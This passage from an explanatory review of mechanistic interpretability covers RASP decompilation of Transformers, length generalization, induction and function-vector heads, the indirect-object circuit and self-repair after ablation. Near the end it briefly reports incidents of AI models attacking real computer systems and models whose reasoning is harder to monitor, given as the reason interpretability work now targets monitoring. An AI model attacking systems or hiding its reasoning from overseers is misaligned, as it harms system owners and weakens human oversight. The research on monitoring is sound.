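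Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, and Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated hundreds of thousands of random RASP programs, compiled them into Transformers with Tracr, and trained a much larger Transformer to translate their weights back into RASP.

Thurnherr and Riesen used about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines. Their decompiler reads each weight matrix as one token, a flattened list of numbers with a label for its layer and role. It then writes the program piece by piece, either continuing from its own earlier output or from the correct earlier code. They tested both on 1,000 new programs:

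| Result | Continuing from its own output | Continuing from the correct code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical to the original program | 26% | 30% |
| Compiles | 91% | 60% |
| Gives the same outputs as the original | 73% | 41% |

The decompiler writes more working code when it continues from its own output, probably because it can stay consistent with its earlier choices. Many of its programs differ from the original in harmless ways. For example, "absolute value" and "replace negatives with zero" are interchangeable when the input is a count. But random programs can also match each other's outputs fairly easily. In a sample of 10,000, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs.

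Baker's decompiler, which predicts the whole program at once, got 73.04% of tokens right but only 0.4% of whole programs. Part of the error comes from the scoring, since one missing line shifts all the later lines and makes them count as wrong. The decompiler also often missed an elementwise operation when Tracr had merged it with another in the same feed-forward layer.

Baker then tried weights that look less like compiled ones. One set came from compressing the residual stream to half its width, as in section 3. Baker made another by training every weight, starting from random values, to reproduce the output of each layer of a compiled model.

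| Weights to decompile | Models in the dataset | Tokens right | Programs at least 90% right | Whole programs right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compiled | 900,000 | 73.04% | 13.27% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 150,000 | 66.38% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Trained to imitate a compiled model | 71,000 | 60.18% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The experiments in the later rows also used fewer training examples and a smaller decompiler, so the decline isn't entirely due to the weights. But even the models in the last row had far more guidance than ordinary training provides.

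Success on compiled weights is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on trained ones. Thurnherr and Riesen name the sparsity of compiled weights, mentioned in section 8, as one obstacle. Their decompiler is also about 1,000 times larger than the models it decompiles. A more basic problem is that it has to be trained on pairs of weights and correct programs, and nobody has the correct program for an ordinarily trained model. The decompiler would output some program for such a model even if the model didn't contain one.

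### Why longer inputs might reveal a program

Behaviour on long inputs offers a clue about which trained models are worth decompiling. A model that has memorized patterns in short inputs will probably fail on longer ones, whereas a general program should still work. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* turned this idea into a conjecture. It predicts that a Transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy on a task will probably generalize to longer inputs if:

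1. One fixed set of weights can solve the task at every length.
2. A short program in RASP-L, the restricted dialect from section 2, can express that solution.
3. The training data rule out any shorter program that works on the training inputs but fails on longer ones.

In one of the paper's tasks, the model receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and counts from one to the other. Models trained on sequences of up to 60 tokens counted almost perfectly at 150 tokens. The researchers found no short RASP-L program for parity or ordinary addition, and models trained on those tasks generalized poorly. Changing the format of the inputs and intermediate steps made short programs possible, and the models then generalized much better.

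The paper suggests that training may find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. It doesn't claim that the resulting weights resemble compiled weights, and it leaves the study of the models' internal workings to later research.

*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) summarizes a more formal account of length generalization by Huang, Yang and others. They prove that, under an idealized model of training, a next-token Transformer generalizes to longer inputs if the task has a program in C-RASP (the counting dialect) extended with position information. Their theory suggests that the Transformer will fail if no such program exists, but they haven't proved this.

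The idealization leaves room for exceptions. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive framework its authors know of, but notes that nobody can compute a general bound on how much training is enough. For example, C-RASP can express certain restricted versions of parity, so the theory predicts that models will generalize on them, but the amount of data required may be astronomical. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) is more sceptical that having a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large Transformer with random starting weights would probably mix many computations together.

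### Rewriting a whole Transformer as a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) test whether models that generalize contain short programs. They rewrite the entire model as a program without training a decompiler, then remove as much of the program as they can.

Their language, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), starts with one-hot variables for the token and position. It changes RASP's operations so that they can hold whatever a trained model has learned:

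| Operation | In RASP | In D-RASP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `select` | True or false for each pair of positions | A numerical score, from a table of query and key values |
| `aggregate` | An even average over the selected positions | An average weighted by the softmax of the summed scores |
| Elementwise operation | A function that the programmer chooses | Any function, including a trained feed-forward layer |
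| `project` | Not included | A table that turns a variable into logits |

Layer normalization is the main obstacle to an exact rewriting, because it divides each vector by an amount that depends on everything in the stream. Huang and colleagues replace that division with a trained constant γ′:

(x − mean) γ / (standard deviation) + β → (x − mean) γ′ + β

The model can then be multiplied out into paths, as Elhage and colleagues did in section 4. Before the first layer, the stream is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. If W_P is the matrix of position vectors, a first-layer head's attention score splits into four tables:

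| Query | Key | Table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token | Token | W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ |
| Token | Position | W_E W_QK W_Pᵀ |
| Position | Token | W_P W_QK W_Eᵀ |
| Position | Position | W_P W_QK W_Pᵀ |

Each table becomes one `select` line. A typical previous-token head mostly uses the last table. The feed-forward layers carry over unchanged as elementwise operations. Huang and colleagues prove that the program computes exactly the same function as the model if the new normalization doesn't change the model's behaviour. Like the token tables in section 4, the program's tables don't depend on the residual stream's arbitrary coordinates.

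The program is exact but enormous. Every head can move every existing variable, and each result is a new variable. With four heads, a layer turns one variable into five, and applying a separate feed-forward function to each doubles the total again. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold per layer. The size formula in the paper gives:

| Layers, with four heads each | Variables at the end | Lines of code |
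| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

Almost all the lines in the largest program compare queries with keys. The fourth layer starts with 2,000 variables, which makes four million pairs for each of its four heads.

### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues use gradient descent to decide which connections to remove. Each connection has a trainable gate. When the gate closes, a learned constant replaces whatever the connection carried. The constant is the same at every position and for every input, so it can't carry any information about the text. Training minimizes

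KL divergence from the original model + λ × expected number of connections

A larger λ gives a shorter program that usually matches the model less closely. The researchers try many values and keep the shortest program that is accurate enough.

To avoid writing out all 16 million lines, they first remove connections between whole components, much as ACDC (section 8) does. They then split the remaining connections into separate paths and remove some of those, and finally remove individual pairs of query and key variables. They also try to split each feed-forward layer into a sum of functions that each read only one variable.

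The method then tries to replace the remaining tables and functions with simple primitives, such as "the key equals the query" or "keep only the largest entry". If no primitive works for a table, the method pushes the table's entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers. If none works for a function, it shows the function's outputs on sample inputs. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of feed-forward operations, leaving the rest for a person to interpret.

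The test of success is match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the model make the same prediction at every position that counted during training. Huang and colleagues require at least 90%, which they say they chose by common sense. The test is strict because a single mismatch fails the whole input. If errors were independent, a program copying 75 tokens would need to agree with the model on about 99.86% of tokens to reach 90%. Errors also can't cancel out, as they could in Redwood's average loss. But a program could still pass while missing a special case that affects one input in ten.

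The final simplification, which substitutes primitives, makes the program more readable but sometimes makes it match the model less closely. Match accuracy fell from 94% to 86% for one counting model and from 92% to 80% for a model that solves three interleaved majority votes.

### Which models they could decompile

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models with one to four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule). For the languages, the model had to list every symbol that could come next. The training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and they counted a model as generalizing if it scored at least 90% on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

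| Best model for each task | Algorithmic tasks | Formal languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalized, decompilation succeeded | 8 | 9 |
| Generalized, decompilation failed | 0 | 5 |
| Did not generalize, decompilation failed | 3 | 3 |
| Did not generalize, decompilation succeeded | 0 | 0 |

The three unsuccessful algorithmic tasks were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated tokens.

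The reduction in size can be dramatic. For finding the most frequent letter in a string, the researchers decompiled a one-layer and a four-layer model, each with four heads. The full programs had 56 and 16,201,616 lines, and both shrank to essentially the same three:

```
counts     = aggregate(no selector, token)
logits     = project(counts, same letter in and out)
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

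With no selector, the head attends equally to every position, so `counts` holds each letter's share of the string. The most common letter gets the highest logit. The four-layer model could have implemented a far more complicated method, but almost none of its extra components affected its predictions.

Other programs reflect the format of the task. The sorting model needs only one layer with one attention head. It writes its answer one number at a time, so it doesn't need Tracr's method of counting smaller numbers. It attends most to numbers slightly larger than the one it has just written, and a feed-forward layer picks the one with the most attention. For the list 10, 15, 4, 9, it writes 9 after 4.

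Three of the nine decompiled languages are less impressive successes because they need no communication between positions. For strings made only of 1s, the program is a constant. For repetitions of "10", and for a run of "a"s followed by runs of "b"s, "c"s, "d"s and "e"s, it is a table that maps the current symbol to the possible next ones.

### The induction program, recovered automatically

In the unique-copy task, the model reads a list in which no token occurs twice, then a separator, and has to repeat the list. The decompiled model has two layers with one head each. Its program, shortened and with some names changed, is:

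```
prev  = aggregate(select(q=pos, k=pos, k == q - 1), token)
match = select(q=token, k=prev, k == q)   # the separator matches BOS
next  = aggregate(match, token)
prediction = softmax(next + bias towards EOS)
```

EOS marks the end. For the list 14, 23, 6, the steps that produce the copy are:

| Current token | What `match` looks for | Where it finds it | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separator | A token preceded by BOS | The first 14 | 14 |
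| 14 | A token preceded by 14 | The first 23 | 23 |
| 23 | A token preceded by 23 | The first 6 | 6 |
| 6 | A token preceded by 6 | The separator | EOS |

In the last row, no ordinary token gets a high score, so the bias towards EOS determines the output.

This is the induction program from section 2, with extra rules for starting and stopping. The pipeline replaced all of the program's operations with primitives, and the result matched the model on 94% of inputs. The program also shows that, of the two mechanisms in section 4, this model uses a previous-token head. Pointer arithmetic was also possible, because position vectors enter the residual stream in these models.

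The program doesn't show how the model stores its variables. The task has 150 ordinary tokens, so Tracr would give `token`, `prev` and `next` 150 dimensions each, or 450 in total. The trained model's residual stream has only 64 dimensions, too few even to give every token its own orthogonal direction. The compiled and trained models would therefore share an algorithm and a division of work but encode the variables very differently.

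A harder version of the task allows repeated tokens but no repeated pairs, so the model has to match two tokens at a time. Huang and colleagues recovered different programs from two points in the same training run. Both programs use separate first-layer heads to fetch the previous token and the one before it, like one of section 2's constructions for longer matches. The earlier program then adds two scores, one for each matching token, which is how section 3 implements "and". In the later program, a feed-forward layer first combines three neighbouring tokens into one variable with an entry for every possible triple. Accuracy was almost the same at both points, so training kept changing the algorithm after the model had solved the task.

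### A bracket program with uniform attention

For strings of one bracket type nested at most four deep, the recovered program has four lines:

```
shares     = aggregate(no selector, token)
allowed    = elementwise_op(shares)
logits     = project(allowed, same symbol in and out)
prediction = sigmoid(logits)
```

The sigmoid turns each logit into a separate yes-or-no judgement, since more than one symbol may be allowed. Write *o*, *c* and *b* for the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and BOS. From the function's outputs on sample inputs, Huang and colleagues inferred these rules:

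- An opening bracket may follow if *o* − *c* < 4*b*.
- A closing bracket may follow if *o* > *c*.
- The string may end if *o* = *c*.

| String so far | *b* | *o* | *c* | Allowed next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0 | `(` or end |
| `(` | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | `(` or `)` |
| `()` | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | `(` or end |
| `((((` | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | `)` |
| `(((()` | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | `(` or `)` |

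There is always exactly one BOS, so (*o* − *c*)/*b* is the current depth. A RASP programmer might well write the same thing. The program matched the model on 99% of inputs.

The uniform attention agrees with the balance condition in section 7, but this is a weak test of the theory because counting is enough for one bracket type. The program therefore doesn't show how the two-type models in section 7 store the equivalent of a stack.

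The models for maximum depths of 2 and 12 used more complicated versions of the method, with different attention weights for opening and closing brackets. In the depth-12 program, one feed-forward operation checks the balance imperfectly and a second corrects some of its errors. Huang and colleagues relate the unequal weights to Wen and colleagues' finding that models can solve bracket tasks with unbalanced attention. Such weights may cause errors on much longer strings, but the depth-2 program was perfectly accurate on strings of length up to 150.

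### When decompilation fails

Huang and colleagues conclude that models that generalize often run simple RASP programs, and they take their method's failure to recover programs from other models as evidence of a more tangled computation. The successful recoveries are good evidence for the first claim because each produces a program that anyone can test against the model. The second claim is harder to support because the method can fail for other reasons.

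Decompilation worked for the bracket models with maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but failed for the one with depth 3. A program for depth 3 certainly exists, because changing the 4 to a 3 in the rules above produces one. The depth-3 model scored 100% on the longest test strings, but it stopped matching the original model when the researchers made its layer normalization linear. The same step caused all five decompilation failures among the languages on which models generalized.

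One of those five languages, the set of strings whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0, is less surprising. C-RASP can't express it, so theory predicted that no such program would turn up. The model still scored 100% at every length, possibly because the random test strings included few hard cases.

A model that depends on normalization may still implement a program. In section 2, dividing by a vector's length was a deliberate step in matching several tokens at once. D-RASP's elementwise operations can be any function, so one of them could in principle carry out the division, though the result might be hard to read. When Huang and colleagues kept the original normalization and only removed connections, most of the models that had failed still needed a large share of their connections. Those models may be more complex, or the pruning may have missed a simpler circuit.

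Snapshots from the unique-copy training run also suggest that the method misses some programs. At step 1,400, the model copied 99.9% of lists correctly at the training lengths and 99.2% at lengths of 51 to 100. Decompilation failed on this snapshot but succeeded on the finished model. Probably the induction circuit was already there at step 1,400 and normalization still affected its output.

The models that didn't generalize are a poor comparison group for a different reason. Some never learned their task properly. Even at the training lengths, the addition model got only 50.0% of answers right and the parity model 93.9%. There is little reason to expect a correct program in a model that makes so many errors.

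Match accuracy also covers inputs of up to 150 tokens, so a program for a model that fails on long inputs has to reproduce the model's mistakes. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only inputs of up to 50 tokens on six models that were nearly perfect at the training lengths but poor at longer ones. They could now decompile three of them. Decompilation still failed for the other three, whose match accuracy was near zero after the change to normalization. So some models that don't generalize to longer inputs still contain a short program for the inputs they can handle.

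Comparing models trained on the same task is fairer, because the same programs are available to all of them. For several algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues also examined models with other architectures or settings, and again only those that generalized could be decompiled. But when they trained ten models per task with different random seeds, the pattern had exceptions:

| Task | Generalized, out of 10 | Decompiled, out of 10 |
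| --- | --- | --- |
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 |
| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 |
| Copy, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 |
| Copy backwards, no repeated tokens | 8 | 9 |

At least three models generalized but couldn't be decompiled, and at least three others were decompiled even though they didn't generalize. Some of these mismatches may be near misses, because both labels depend on a 90% cutoff. The results in the table also depend heavily on the seed. Only one counting model in ten generalized, although the task has a short program.

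The main results are even less typical of ordinary training because, for each task, Huang and colleagues tried 108 combinations of layers, heads, width, learning rate and dropout and kept the model that generalized best. This is a sensible way to test whether training can produce a readable program, but it doesn't show how often training does so.

A short program can also contain a complicated step. For strings with an even number of "a"s, the program finds the position of BOS and passes it, with the current position, to a trained feed-forward layer that computes whether the distance between them is even or odd, which is the entire problem. The program has only five lines, but people understand its key operation only from sample outputs. Counting lines gives such a function, or a 150-by-150 table, the same weight as a simple equality test.

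Huang and colleagues chose absolute position embeddings, which give each position its own vector, because the theory of length generalization is best developed for them. Most current language models encode positions differently, so the translation would need changes to work on those models. Tables indexed by position also stop at the largest position the model supports, like the tables in a Tracr model. A primitive such as "one position back" avoids this limit, and many of the recovered programs don't use positions at all.

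## Induction heads and circuits in larger language models

Almost every model in section 10 learned a single task. A language model uses the same weights to continue news stories, computer code and every other kind of text in its training data, so an induction head shares the network with many other mechanisms and may perform several functions.

Induction heads are still easy to find in such models. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) searched for them in eight small open models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. It measured each head's prefix-matching score, which is how much attention the head gives to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. The best head in each model scored between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head.

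Saldaña Ulloa tested how much copying depends on that head by setting its output to zero and measuring how much worse the model became at completing repeated sequences. A second test did the same to the whole feed-forward block in the head's layer. Negative numbers mean copying improved.

| Model | Top head's score | Damage from removing the head | Damage from removing the feed-forward block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
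| DistilGPT-2 | 0.946 | 0.097 | 0.258 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.935 | −0.056 | 0.123 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.964 | 0.009 | 0.109 |
| OPT-125M | 0.937 | 0.466 | 0.144 |
| OPT-350M | 0.949 | 0.039 | 0.096 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.869 | 1.413 | 2.158 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.978 | 1.652 | 0.650 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.971 | 0.094 | −0.270 |

The intact models scored between 11.4 and 17.7 on the same scale, so removing the top head never lowered a model's score by more than about an eighth. Removing the feed-forward block lowered the score more in five of the eight models. In the other three, and only in those, removing the top head lowered the score significantly more than removing a random head. Saldaña Ulloa concludes only that induction circuits contribute to copying, and doesn't claim that attention matters more than the feed-forward layers. The comparison is also uneven, since a feed-forward block in GPT-2 small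 has 24 times as many weights as a single head.

### Many heads for one job

A head can have a near-perfect score and still be dispensable, partly because the score only measures where the head attends. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads to the training examples that shaped them, got worse results when it defined induction heads by their attention and ignored what they write.

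The main reason is probably that other heads do the same work. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested this in GPT-2 small by replacing the outputs of groups of heads with their averages. It measured the induction gain, which is how much better the model predicts random tokens the second time they appear. Replacing the five heads that behave most clearly like induction heads removed 60.8% of the gain. Replacing the group of thirty heads they belong to removed 94.7%, while replacing random groups of the same size, spread over the same layers, typically removed 1.9%.

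Most of the other 25 heads had almost no effect individually, and the paper concludes that they contain redundant mechanisms. They needn't all be induction heads, since removing the heads that supply the keys would also stop the copying. The result held in six models, the largest being Pythia-2.8B. In the bigger models, though, the group can include more than half of a layer's heads, so removing it is not a very specific test.

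Copying doesn't require this many heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, using a score of 0.3 as the cutoff. When the researchers gave the model a separate component for copying from the context, the rest of the network formed only four induction heads, and the model copied better. Singh and colleagues' small models in section 5 could also do their task with a single induction head when no others were available.

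### Function-vector heads and few-shot learning

Olsson and colleagues claimed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as the drop in loss between the 50th token and the 500th. Many researchers instead use the term to mean few-shot learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples and then a new case. In one of Sun and Toneva's tasks, the prompt pairs "tree" with "noun", "run" with "verb" and "quick" with "adverb", then gives "fluffy", for which the answer is "adjective". Plain induction can't produce this answer because neither "fluffy" nor "adjective" appears earlier in the prompt.

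Function-vector heads are a different explanation. Their output encodes the task itself, here something like "name the part of speech". In 2024, Todd and colleagues introduced the usual way to find them. A researcher averages a head's output over many prompts for one task, inserts the average into a prompt whose example answers are shuffled, and measures how much more likely the correct answer becomes.

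Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models. Ablations showed that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models.

The same head can rank highly on both measures, so removing the top induction heads may also remove some function-vector heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by excluding the top 2% of function-vector heads from its ranking of induction heads, and vice versa. It tested an ordinary model, a model that gained layers during training, and a model that runs the same layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the score based on loss at different positions.

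That score measures the gap between early and late loss, which may explain part of the difference. Removing function-vector heads also hurt predictions fairly early in the text. If an ablation raises the early loss from 3.0 to 3.2 and the late loss from 2.6 to 2.8, the gap is still 0.4, so the score does not change even though predictions got worse.

So the original claim holds up better under its original definition, but it is probably wrong as a claim about few-shot learning in larger models. Induction may still matter indirectly, because Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training. They speculate that learning induction makes the more complex mechanism easier to learn.

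Other evidence suggests that copying matters most early in training. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) followed several language models on questions where copying from the context competes with the correct answer. In OLMo-2-7B, the direct contribution of the heads that favoured copying peaked at 0.71 nats after 9 billion tokens and was below 0.10 by 336 billion. But silencing these heads had as large an effect after 1,049 billion tokens as after 168 billion, so they still influenced the output. A handful of heads couldn't explain the behaviour, since no model had sets of five that consistently accounted for half the effect of blocking attention to the relevant tokens.

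### The indirect-object circuit

Induction heads also work as parts of larger circuits. The best-known example is GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect-object identification, the task from section 8 of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced it in 2022 and found 26 heads. The main steps are:

| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
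| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token heads | The word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads and induction heads | The second "John" | Detect that this name has appeared already |
| S-inhibition heads | The final "to" | Fetch that information and steer later attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it |

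As in section 4, the induction heads attend from the second "John" to the word after the first one, "and". Predicting "and" would not help here, and later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a sign that "John" is a repeat. The same matching step can therefore be part of two different programs, depending on which components use the result.

A programmer could solve the task by counting each name and printing the one that occurs once. GPT-2's method is recognizably similar, but it detects the repeated name in two ways, uses several heads for most steps, and includes heads that lower the score of the correct name.

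Other language models seem to use a different method. According to Sun and Toneva, Merullo and colleagues found the same circuit in GPT-2 small and medium, and Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models of all sizes share a circuit of their own. Larger Pythia models used more components to carry out the same algorithm.

Sun and Toneva used this difference to test congruity, their measure from section 8 of whether two models share an algorithm. They made ten variants of each model and compared activations on 200 sentences. The models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 within one and 0.92 within the other. A few pairs didn't fit this pattern. For example, Pythia-160M was close to GPT-2 medium, possibly because their name-mover heads are similar.

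These scores are weaker evidence for two algorithms than they seem. Sun and Toneva made the variants by altering components that earlier studies had placed outside the circuit, so the test depends on those studies being right. The two families also differ in their training data and in how they encode positions, and either difference could make their activations harder to match with a linear map. A useful control would be to measure congruity on a task that GPT-2 and Pythia are known to solve in the same way. High congruity there would make the score of 0.13 much more convincing.

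### Self-repair after ablation

When Wang and colleagues removed GPT-2's name-mover heads, the model's preference for "Mary" fell much less than they expected. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, had started copying the name instead, an effect researchers call self-repair.

Backup heads make the effect of an ablation hard to interpret. Suppose a name mover normally adds 3 to the logit for "Mary", and removing it makes a backup head raise its contribution from 0 to 2. The logit falls by only 1, so the measured effect is a third of the name mover's contribution.

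Normalization can hide part of the effect of removing a head, even if no other head changes its output. Suppose the residual stream is (4, 3), where the first number counts towards "Mary" and one head supplied 2 of the 4. Dividing by the stream's length of 5 gives a readout of 0.8. Without the head, the stream is (2, 3) and its length is about 3.6, so the readout is 0.55. If the length had stayed at 5, the readout would have fallen to 0.4, so the rescaling hides almost 40% of the drop.

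Self-repair differs from redundancy, where several heads do the same job all along. Removing one head at a time can't distinguish the two, so GPT-2's 25 nearly inert heads could include cases of both. Heads can also compensate for each other during training. In Pythia-160M, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that some heads' induction scores fell significantly while others rose. In the much smaller Pythia-14M, the scores mostly moved in the same direction, by at most about 0.1.

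A small drop after an ablation is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use a component. Automated methods such as ACDC rely on these drops, so they could discard a name mover and keep its backup. Researchers can measure a head's direct contribution in the intact model by holding later components at their normal values when they ablate it. They can also remove the head together with its likely backups to test whether the model can still do the task without the whole group. Tracr's compiled models don't have this problem because only one component writes each variable.

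### Less emphasis on complete explanations

Circuit research depends on picking a narrow behaviour. Sun and Toneva point out that for next-token prediction in general, a search may show only that the entire model matters. To break the problem up, they compared GPT-2's predictions of different kinds of token with its part-of-speech circuit. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and significantly higher for closing brackets, closing quotation marks and sentence-ending punctuation. For articles and prepositions it was no different from the average. These results hint at a shared syntactic computation but fall far short of explaining how GPT-2 predicts text.

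Anthropic, whose researchers first described induction heads, has moved away from seeking a complete account of how networks work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities have changed substantially over the past year. Its long-term goal had been to split a network into understandable components and describe how they interact, but its work is now meant to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

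Much of the post's case for the change is about urgency. Anthropic wants to catch misbehaviour during training and deployment, and to investigate incidents such as its models' attacks on real computer systems. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful for these purposes. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitoring a model's internal activity doesn't require a full description of its algorithms.

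Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they can measure progress directly. The team includes Nanda, who led the work on modular addition in section 6, and Conmy, who led the work on ACDC in section 8. Barez and colleagues list both the pragmatic and the ambitious approach among six directions in current research.

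Some researchers think the outlook for interpreting larger models has improved. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its main examples of superposition. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

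*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by examining what neurons write as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to seemingly unrelated prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about John the evangelist, and it promotes "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

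If these findings hold up, feed-forward neurons in large models are more like named variables in a program than most researchers had assumed. The findings wouldn't rule out superposition in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons.
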